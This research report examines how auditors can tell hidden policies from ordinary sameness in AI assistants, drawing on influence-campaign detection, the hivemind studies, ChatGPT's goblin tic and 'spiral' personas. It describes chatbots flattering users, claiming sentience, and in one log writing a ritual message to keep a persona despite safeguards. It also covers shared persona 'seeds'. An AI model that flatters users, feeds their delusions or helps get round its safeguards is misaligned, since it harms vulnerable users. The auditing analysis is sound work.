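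The detectors that compared texts, links or meaning also had to account for how much each channel published. In early tests, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns, because channels that report the same events produce many similar posts. The researchers divided the number of matching posts by a measure of the two channels' total output. With this adjustment, a small group that devotes much of its output to the same message stands out from large news channels.

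Quiet campaigns were harder to detect than the 0.87 in the table suggests. If an analyst reviewed the ten channels that the meaning detector rated most suspicious, at most one would usually belong to the campaign. The others would be real channels with unusually similar output. A campaign channel may rank above most real channels and still fall outside the top ten.

Writing style might provide another clue. The researchers also used Qwen2.5 to simulate real Telegram channels, and a simple classifier distinguished the simulated posts from the real ones with a score of 0.96 on the same scale. But Qwen2.5 is about two years old, and an operator might use a newer model or edit the text.

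In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tried combining several weak signals into one score, using more than 350,000 messages from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities. The signals were the variety of a source's vocabulary, the burstiness of its posting, the three-word phrases it shared with other sources, and the similarity of its posts in meaning.

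IntelSlava, a pro-Russian channel, had the highest combined score for four of the six news events in the study. Rybar, also pro-Russian, scored highest for similarity of meaning but came last overall. It writes in Russian, so its vocabulary counted as varied and it shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single signal is enough.

A more basic problem with their combined score is that the data contain no confirmed campaign to check it against. The most widely shared phrases included "president donald trump," "rare earth metals" and "islamic revolutionary guard corps." Any outlet covering American diplomacy, the talks about Ukraine's minerals or the conflict with Iran would need those words. Without comparable channels known to be independent, a high score may mean only that several channels reported the same news in the same language.

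Coordinated accounts may not need a script. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 language-model users. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 acted as ordinary users. In one version the ten knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly discussed strategy and voted on it. Knowing their teammates produced nearly as much coordination as the discussions did. The ten users' posts also grew more alike as they became better organized, although nobody had given them wording to copy. The researchers gave all ten the same goal, so similar posts in such a case still reflect a common instruction, though not one about wording.

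### When the supporters are genuine

People who agree with each other also share links, repeat slogans and post at the same time. A union may give its members a template letter to send to politicians, and a protest movement may ask supporters to use one hashtag on the day of a march. These people coordinate openly and mean what they post. Others post similar things without any plan when a joke or a piece of news spreads. A method that measures similarity can easily flag any of these groups as a covert campaign.

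Pacheco and colleagues accept this limit. They designed their method to find coordination whether its intent is malicious or benign, and they recommend inspecting the clusters by hand to learn which it is. Even close inspection may not be enough to tell. Earlier researchers had labeled certain accounts as coordinated in a collection of 11 million tweets about the 2019 British election. Di Marco and colleagues used this collection but avoid calling the accounts inauthentic, because the data could not show whether they were genuine.

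The labels in that collection have another weakness. They mark influential users whose similarity scores were in the top 1%. Every collection has a top 1%, so this cutoff flags users even when there is no campaign. It can't establish whether their scores are higher than genuine enthusiasm would produce.

Di Marco and colleagues also studied state-backed campaigns that a platform had identified and removed. For each campaign, the data included a comparison group of accounts that had used the same hashtags at about the same time but had no known part in the operation. Researchers can then compare the campaign accounts with people who cared about the same subject, rather than with the average user, who may never post about politics.

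In the TeleTwin tests, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cutoff so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it wrongly flagged. For campaigns with four posts a day, the meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. For the quiet campaign in which each channel had its own voice, it flagged 16.6%. At that rate, if ten campaign channels were hidden among 195 real ones, the detector would catch eight and wrongly flag about 32, so four out of five flagged channels would be real.

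The detectors also falsely flagged some groups of channels more often than others. In that quiet campaign, the meaning detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that compile public information about the war, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared words had a different bias, and during the war between Israel and Iran it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). Percentages from so few channels are rough, but the political side that looked most suspicious evidently depended on the detector. Channels that relay the same agencies or official sources are especially likely to be mistaken for a campaign.

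A detector can also mistake a campaign's audience for its members. In a further test, the researchers added campaign channels to their simulation of Telegram. When ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to restate its stories in their own words. When the campaign reworded its posts, 15 ordinary channels did this in each of two runs, and the meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 as campaign members. When no ordinary channel could see the campaign, none repeated its stories. Real people persuaded by a campaign might look suspicious for the same reason. Similar posts show that a message has spread, but account histories and the order of events are better evidence of who started it.

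### When one model plays every speaker

In the same simulation, Qwen played 100 of the channels, each with its own title, description, language, posting rate and sample posts from a real channel. The other 20 channels replayed real messages from official sources and state media. The more serious problem was that the meaning detector barely did better than guessing in this simulation, with scores of 0.57 to 0.61, although it had found every campaign that posted four times a day in the real Telegram data. To catch 80% of the simulated campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

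Part of the reason is that the campaign channels published more ordinary posts in the simulation than in the earlier tests, so campaign posts made up a smaller share of their total. The main reason was that ordinary channels had much higher coordination scores in the simulation. With no campaign involved, a typical channel scored 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 in the real data. In the simulation, one model was reacting to the same news in 100 slightly different roles. Antonakaki and Ioannidis observe that this ordinary background already resembled a coordinated campaign by the detector's measure.

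An assistant's conversations resemble the simulation much more than they do real Telegram channels. Searching for scripts in newspapers works because 46 sets of editors would normally make different choices, and linking accounts works because strangers don't normally share the same obscure pages. An assistant's conversations all have one author, so they lack that independence.

Auditors of an assistant can still try to obtain the other two things these methods rely on. One is a benign comparison, like the weather and soccer reports or the accounts that used the same hashtags without joining a campaign. The other is confirmation from outside the text, such as a leaked directive.

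## How alike ordinary answers are

An assistant's answers resemble each other even when nobody has told it what to say, so auditors need to know how much resemblance is normal. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure this, concluded that language models, even from different companies, give strikingly similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. In September 2026, another group reexamined the evidence and got much the same similarity scores, but argued that the study had compared its scores with the wrong baseline.

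### Fifty answers to the same request

Jiang and colleagues took about 26,000 requests that allow many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a story, from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that make word choice quite random.

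The researchers then turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of answers to the same request. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers picked at random from the whole collection scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Different models' answers to the same request were also very alike, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

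Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching." Two of the Qwen models, which come from one company, wrote the same motto for a page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues don't know why models from different companies matched, but suggest that the models may have learned from the same data or from text that other models wrote.

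Their most famous example is the request "Write a metaphor about time." The researchers plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map and saw two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The researchers collected 31,250 human judgments of the models' answers but no answers written by people, so the study didn't test how much people's answers differ. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where Jiang is a doctoral student, may be right when it says in its article about the award that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten different ones.

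### A harder comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison with random pairs. One answer in such a pair might introduce an invented religion while the other explains what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen, so the two would score low however repetitive the model was. They repeated the comparison with answers from 43 models, shared by the original team, and found a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, even if people wrote them.

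A harder proposed comparison uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Such answers share a topic, a language and a rough length, so their similarity shows how much of the score comes from the request.

The researchers sorted the answers by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped answers whose embeddings were close together. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned one main idea to each of 100 answers per request. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method, with 32% scoring above 0.8, and 0.70 by the second, with 20% above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same point.

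The harder comparison doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of their pairs scored above 0.8, even at settings meant to increase variety, which is 1.9 times the 32% and 3.1 times the 20%. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the remaining convergence is real, though smaller than the original comparison made it look.

Even the remaining difference is hard to interpret, because the pairs with different ideas exclude, by design, every case in which two answers share an idea. If 50 people wrote metaphors about time, some would also choose a river, and pairs of their answers might well exceed 0.8 more often than the pairs with different ideas do. The ratios therefore can't show whether models repeat ideas more often than people would.

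Another of the original statistics has a similar problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 1,250 answers from their 25 models, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. If every model kept to its own kind of answer, the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, a random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125, giving an expected count of 25 × 0.875 ≈ 22. The observed average lies between these two values, and nobody has measured what the count would be for 25 truly varied writers.

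### Three measures of sameness

Whether a set of answers looks repetitive also depends on the measure. Three are useful here:

- **Mean pairwise cosine similarity** is the average similarity over all pairs of answers. Five answers form ten pairs.
- **The share of the commonest idea** is the fraction of answers that express it.
- **The effective number of ideas** is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same amount of variety.

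To calculate the effective number, take each idea's share of the answers, p, and work out the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The effective number is e^H. Four equally common ideas give exactly 4, and a rare fifth idea would add only a little.

Take an invented set of five metaphors about time, in which three answers use a river, one a thief and one a weaver. Suppose that two answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.9 and two with different ideas 0.7. Three of the ten pairs match two rivers, so the mean is (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.7) ÷ 10 = 0.76. The commonest idea has a share of 60%. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95, so the effective number of ideas is e^0.95 ≈ 2.6. The table compares this set with two others:

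| Five answers | Mean similarity | Share of commonest idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivers, a thief, a weaver | 0.76 | 60% | 2.6 |
| Three rivers, two thieves | 0.78 | 60% | 2.0 |
| Five rivers in more varied wording, with every pair at 0.76 | 0.76 | 100% | 1.0 |

The most common idea has the same share in the first two sets, but their effective numbers differ. The first and third sets have the same mean similarity, even though every answer in the third makes the same comparison. This matters for detecting a hidden policy because an operator could tell an assistant to make a certain point every time but vary the wording. The share of the most common idea would then jump, but mean similarity might not change.

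Similarity scores only roughly indicate whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a typical request, a pair of answers with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Counting ideas avoids this weakness, but someone has to decide what counts as one idea. For example, the answers look less varied if tides and oceans count as kinds of river.

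Pooling can hide repetition too. Schaeffer and colleagues borrow an illustration from ecology, in which two forests contain the same 50 species. Every small plot in one forest contains all 50, while each plot in the other contains only one, which varies from plot to plot. A species count for the whole forest is the same in both cases. Similarly, suppose that an assistant recommends four newspapers equally often. It might recommend all four in every region, or a different one in each of four regions. If auditors pool the regions, the effective number is 4 in both cases, but in the second case it is 1 within each region.

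### One river, many smaller streams

Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 604 answers (80.5%), a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures total more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors to choose from.

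Of the 617 answers that gave just one metaphor, 85.1% used the river and no other metaphor exceeded 5.2%, so one metaphor dominated and the rest were rare. The effective number of metaphors was 1.86, which on its own could be misread as two equally common metaphors, and so as support for the claim of two clusters.

Of 2,150 answers from the original team's 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Jiang and colleagues drew their map from a different selection of 25 models, so weaving may have been more common there. In the new data, a two-dimensional map of the embeddings captured only 25% to 41% of the variation among answers on a topic. Clustering algorithms found anywhere from 4 to 52 groups, depending on the method and the topic, though a few coarse settings found exactly two in the original team's answers.

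The count of rivers is much more reliable than any count of clusters. A separate run of Claude Fable 5 labeled 100 of the 750 answers without seeing the first set of labels, and the two runs agreed for all 100 on whether a river was present.

The closest thing to a reply from the original team is the current text of their paper, which is more cautious than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The caption of the map now describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" instead of two primary clusters, and the paper states that randomly paired answers are not a matched baseline. It still describes a pronounced hivemind effect, and the critics' own data give this some support, since answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.805.

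For auditors, what the two teams agree on matters more than what they dispute. Models from three competing companies used the same metaphor in four out of five answers, and there is no reason to think anyone instructed them to. An idea can therefore dominate an assistant's answers without a hidden policy. But time was an unusually repetitive subject. When Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of metaphors on 12 topics by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the sample on time but only 23% of the sample on nature.

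### How alike people's answers are

The river comparison may dominate the models' answers because people use it so often. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. To test this explanation, they paid people online to answer three of the requests, but they dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

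Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, got around this by using answers that volunteers had already written for a public collection. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each request 50 times. They used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, and much the same settings.

The table compares their results with those of the other two studies. The studies used different requests and models, and Schaeffer and colleagues report medians instead of means, so small differences between rows mean little.

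| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, models expressing different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
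| Same request, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, since both involve separate authors. The models' answers were more alike by about 0.09. Comparing one model with several people gives a larger difference, 0.20, but part of that is because a single author tends to repeat themselves. An assistant's conversations also have a single author, so a similarity of 0.86 on an ordinary request would not be a reason to suspect a script.

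The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, which could have distorted the comparison. To check, Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters and compared short strings of letters instead of embeddings. The difference between one model and several people barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.138 on that scale.

The size of the effect depended on the language. The models' answers were generally more repetitive in languages they handled well. In Basque, which they handle poorly, different models' answers were less alike than different people's. Some of the variety came from the smallest models producing gibberish in some languages, which counts as diverse.

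This is the best human baseline of the three studies, but it has only three answers per request, too few to show how common an idea is among people. The study also didn't test proprietary models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Moving people the same way without an instruction

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides a baseline for similar effects on users too. These might seem more suspicious than similar metaphors, because if an assistant moves many people toward the same policies, perhaps someone wants it to. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1.

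Three quarters of the participants discussed one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. The others talked about travel. Everyone rated their support for the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The models were not told to persuade anyone. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only system prompt in the policy conversations was an instruction not to reveal the model's name or company. The suggested opening message was a request for the model to be a "discussion partner."

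The researchers compared the changes in opinion with the results of earlier deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. All 65 proposals came from four polls held between 2019 and 2023.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. Chance alone would produce an association this strong about 2% of the time for the proposals on US politics and 1% of the time for those on chatbots. The travel conversations showed no such association, so the policy discussions evidently caused it. After discussing policy, about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the political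 proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones.

The models didn't reproduce all of the polls' results. Deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on average, while conversations with the models left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have agreed too readily with what each user already thought, but they didn't test this.

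The study therefore shows that an assistant can move people in a consistent direction without an instruction to do so. One likely reason is that the models and the polls' experts presented similar facts and arguments. The experiment can't rule out that the companies also trained a leaning into their models, but it seems unlikely that six competitors secretly chose leanings that happened to match the polls. If ordinary assistants tend to raise support for a proposal, seeing an assistant do so is about as probable with a hidden policy as without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

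Finding that one assistant moved people differently from the rest would be more informative, but Hewitt and colleagues looked for this and found no convincing case. The models differed on one of the 12 topics, emissions targets, at a level that chance would produce 1% of the time. Across 12 topics, chance would produce at least one such result about 11% of the time (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%). The study could also have missed modest differences, because each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people.

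### What a sound baseline requires

The baseline should use the same requests as the suspect answers, because requests differ greatly in how much variety they allow. In the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, the typical similarity of answers with different ideas was 0.26 for one request and 0.90 for another. A single cutoff of 0.8 would make varied answers to the second request look repetitive and might miss real repetition in answers to the first. Average similarity can also change when users start asking about different things, even if the assistant stays the same.

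Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change how similar the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of the answers from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that fit no clear idea. A company could put a sentence like the one about the poet in its system prompt for purely artistic reasons, and auditors would see the answers change.

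The baseline should also come from the same version of the model, at the same settings. A new version can bring new habits that nobody planned, as with ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Auditors may not be able to query an old version later. When Schaeffer and colleagues went back to check the effect of a slightly different request, providers had withdrawn two of the study's 15 models. Auditors therefore need to collect and keep ordinary answers before they suspect anything.

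Auditors should keep the answers, not just the scores, because scores from different embedding models aren't comparable. Davey and colleagues scored the same human answers with two embedding models and got average scores of 0.66 and 0.73. With the original answers, auditors can score both sets the same way and use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference.

Finally, auditors need human answers to the same requests, similar in length and shown to have been written without a chatbot. These can't replace answers from the same model, because an assistant with no hidden policy will usually be more repetitive than a group of people. Human answers help when the model may have had a lean from the start, leaving no earlier version without it for comparison. Suppose an assistant recommends the same retirement plan in 85% of its answers. If 80% of independent financial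 advisers recommend that plan for the same clients, the assistant's answers need no special explanation. If only 20% do, something has narrowed the assistant's advice, and auditors have good reason to investigate its training and instructions.

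## ChatGPT's goblins and the "spiral" personas

In late 2025 ChatGPT began mentioning goblins much more often, although nobody at OpenAI had asked it to. Earlier that year, many of its users had posted about AI characters that claimed to have awakened and talked constantly about spirals. In both cases similar wording appeared across many conversations, and nobody has found an instruction to persuade people that would explain it. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward used in training. The spirals are harder to explain, partly because the evidence comes from public posts and donated chats instead of OpenAI's own records.

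### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so staff began checking the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the number of answers behind the percentages.

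With GPT-5.4, both users and staff noticed a bigger increase, and a second analysis found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and creature words were especially common among people who had picked "Nerdy." The system prompt for that personality told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin":

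66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 27

Its share of the goblins was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses. The contrast with the other personalities is even greater, because the remaining 97.5% of responses contained only 33.3% of the mentions:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities if the model had only been copying an internet trend.

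The playful prompt partly explained the habit, but the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither word, so a difference in subject couldn't explain a difference in score.

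The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of the 21 would favor creatures about 1.3% of the time. This would be modest evidence by itself, especially since the researchers singled out this reward because it stood out from the others. It is more convincing given that goblins were also concentrated in the Nerdy personality's answers.

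The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy's answers, but users who hadn't chosen Nerdy were seeing them too. The researchers tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion in each case. If Nerdy's rate doubled from 78 to 156 mentions per 10,000 answers, for example, and the rate elsewhere doubled from 1 to 2, Nerdy would still mention goblins 78 times as often. A strong concentration in one group of users therefore doesn't mean that the others are unaffected.

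OpenAI thinks later training can spread such a habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples for that model or its successor. If a reward favors answers that mention goblins, more of those examples will mention goblins, and the model trained on them becomes more likely to do the same. The researchers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as words the model overused, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

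*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. It recommends measuring both the share of answers that contain the expression and the share in which a reader judges it out of place. If "frog" appears in 50 of 10,000 answers but is out of place in only 2, the shares are 0.5% and 0.02%. Auditors looking for a hidden policy need both figures, because a product's name belongs in an answer to someone who asked about the product.

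OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward that favored them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This increase supports OpenAI's explanation, because removing a prompt wouldn't undo what the model had already learned. A more direct test would train the same model with and without the reward, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

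### What only the company could check

The investigators found where the habit was concentrated, compared matched answers and then inspected the rewards. Outsiders who suspected the personality setting could have done some of this by asking ChatGPT the same questions under each personality and counting mentions of goblins. But only OpenAI could calculate each personality's share of all responses, see how training had scored individual answers, measure the habit partway through training, or search the training examples.

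Outsiders mostly relied on their own conversations. According to Financial Radars' *OpenAI Chases Goblins, Gremlins From Answers* (2026), a Google employee, Barron Roth, shared logs in which GPT-5.5 kept using "goblin" as a casual word for "thing." Such reports can show that a habit exists, but as Wu and colleagues point out, they can't isolate its cause in training.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* (2026) reported that a file OpenAI had published with Codex included an instruction forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) describes OpenAI's explanation as a response to the attention that followed. OpenAI had added the instruction to suppress a habit that came from training, but someone who saw both the goblins and the instruction might have assumed that the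 instruction caused them.

Removing the lines about goblins from Codex's instructions could have settled whether they caused the habit or suppressed it. Mentions of goblins should become less common if the lines caused them and more common if the lines suppressed them. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the lines, for anyone who wanted the goblins back.

### Spirals, flames and alchemical symbols

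In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes what Lopez calls spiral personas. These were characters that AI assistants, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, adopted in conversation. The personas claimed to be self-aware and treated "the Spiral" as an almost religious symbol of unity and growth.

The personas shared a vocabulary. They called their self-awareness "the Flame" and often called the user a "Flamebearer." "The Ache" usually referred to their lack of memory from one chat to the next, and users called the human-AI pair a "dyad." Many posts contained rows of emojis and alchemical symbols, especially triangles. Users published manifestos that the AI had mostly written, started forums and campaigned for AI rights. In CivAI's follow-up, *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez estimates that about 30% of cases led to such a project.

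Lopez compared the timing of the posts with changes to ChatGPT:

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Spiral personas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | Almost none until January 2025, then a few |
| March 27, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o | Numbers rise sharply around the start of April |
| April 10, 2025 | ChatGPT can remember past chats | The rise has already begun |
| Late April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o flatter users more | The rise has already begun |
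| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o but restores it within days | Activity declines |

The rise began before both the new memory feature and the flattering update of late April, which people had blamed and OpenAI soon withdrew. Neither can have started it unless OpenAI was already testing the change on some users. Lopez thinks such testing is possible for memory but doubts that the tests were large enough, and considers the March 27 update a more likely cause.

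The dates are less precise than they look in the table, because Lopez inferred them mostly from Reddit posts, in which people often described an awakening some time after it happened. The decline is also hard to interpret. About half of the accounts Lopez tracked had stopped posting about spirals by March 2026, but GPT-4o was back within days of its retirement, and people often lose interest in a subject after seven months anyway.

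Some of the wording clearly passed from user to user. People shared "seeds," short prompts meant to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's assistant, and "spores," longer descriptions meant to recreate a particular persona in a new chat or a different model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they produced a spiral persona about half the time.

A commenter on Lopez's post, who had gone through the experience, said they had asked the AI to condense its persona into a short text. The commenter reported that this text recreated the persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to abandon it. So users can carry similar wording between rival companies' assistants without the companies' involvement.

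Lopez's informal survey can't show how common spiral personas were. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and found only a few full transcripts. The survey leaves out people who never posted about such conversations and people whose assistants never mentioned spirals. The shared vocabulary may also be partly a result of how Lopez searched. Lopez treats alchemical triangles as a good sign of a spiral persona, and accounts selected for their symbols will appear to have those symbols in common.

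### Nineteen people's conversations

Researchers can use private chats to see what happened before anyone posted about it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations that 19 people had with chatbots. The "spirals" in the title are conversations that draw a person deeper into false beliefs, whether or not anyone mentions the spiral symbol. The researchers found participants through an online survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots and referrals from journalists.

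They defined 28 categories of message, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient or the user expressing a delusion, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label every message. In a sample of 560 decisions, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Its reliability varied greatly between categories, and for the chatbot's claims about what it could do, its agreement with people was little better than chance.

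The chatbots flattered the user in more than 70% of their messages. They told users that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. All the participants discussed awakening, consciousness or similar themes. AI sentience was a central theme for about half of them, and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light.

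These 19 people don't represent chatbot users in general. They or their families had all noticed a harm, and they were willing to share very private material. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, which is why delusions appear in every log. The researchers also had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so the study can't show whether the chatbots flattered these users more than others.

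Their figures on models need the same caution. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, but that doesn't show it was mainly responsible, because it was also the model most people were using. In a rough calculation, Lopez cites an estimate that GPT-4o handled 65% of ChatGPT queries at the time. By that estimate, its share of the harmful chats was only about 1.25 times its share of ordinary use, whereas Nerdy's share of goblin mentions was 27 times its share of responses. With 19 participants, some of whom wrote tens of thousands of messages, a difference that small could easily reflect a few people's habits.

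The study also measured themes instead of particular words. A chatbot that talked about awakening counted the same whether it mentioned the Flame or used ordinary English, so the results can't show how far Lopez's vocabulary had spread in private chats.

However, in one log, a user clearly carried a persona between chats. The user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The user then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior." Someone who read only the later chats might think the same character had appeared independently each time, when the user had introduced it by pasting in the message.

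### Four explanations for the shared vocabulary

One explanation is that the themes come from the model. In CivAI's article, Lopez reports that GPT-4o produces them consistently without a seed or much encouragement, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Anthropic saw something similar when it let copies of its own model, Claude Opus 4, talk to each other. The conversations tended to drift into mysticism and talk of consciousness, and one message was full of spiral emojis.

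A commenter on Lopez's original post also described language models writing about recursion, the void and their own awareness in 2023, long before the spiral communities existed. Models from several companies may therefore tend to produce these themes, much as they often use rivers in metaphors about time. But if GPT-4o had this tendency from the start, either the March update must have strengthened it or users must have discovered and spread it to cause the sudden rise almost a year later.

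Memory could help a persona last, because an assistant that remembers earlier chats can keep using the same names and symbols. This explains similarities among one person's conversations, but not between strangers' conversations, unless the strangers started with the same material.

Flattery has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. In another, models trained to sound warmer endorsed false beliefs more often. A flattering assistant would readily agree that it had awakened if a user suggested it. But it would also agree with users who preferred angels or aliens, so flattery alone should produce many different mythologies. Lopez found a few personas that opposed spiralism, apparently mirroring their users' opinions.

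Copying between users best explains why the same unusual words and symbols kept recurring. People also had an ordinary motive for copying. One commenter argued that someone who believes a persona is a sentient being in distress may spread its messages out of kindness, just as religious believers share scripture. Lopez thinks the personas also helped motivate users by encouraging them to feel important.

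Lopez offers one piece of evidence against copying. Some users were upset to find their private "insights" in other people's posts and thought somebody had stolen them, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied anything. But people forget where they first saw a phrase. Even if these users had never seen each other's posts, their conversations weren't independent, because the users were all talking to the same model.

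The evidence best fits a combination of causes. The model probably supplied the themes, and users made the vocabulary more uniform by sharing it, while memory and flattery kept the conversations going. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and in March 2026 Lopez had still not found a convincing explanation for where spiralism came from.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

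The table lists a test for each explanation. OpenAI could run all four using its records and old versions of the model, while outsiders could attempt some with models that are still available.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model tendency | Ask versions from before and after March 27 the same questions, without memory or seeds | The vocabulary appears anyway, and more often after the update |
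| Memory | Repeat a series of chats with memory on and with it off | The vocabulary builds up mainly with memory on |
| Flattery | Have some test users welcome mystical claims and others challenge them | The assistant follows each user's attitude |
| Copying | Find the first use of each term in users' private chats | Users paste or type it first, after seeing it online |

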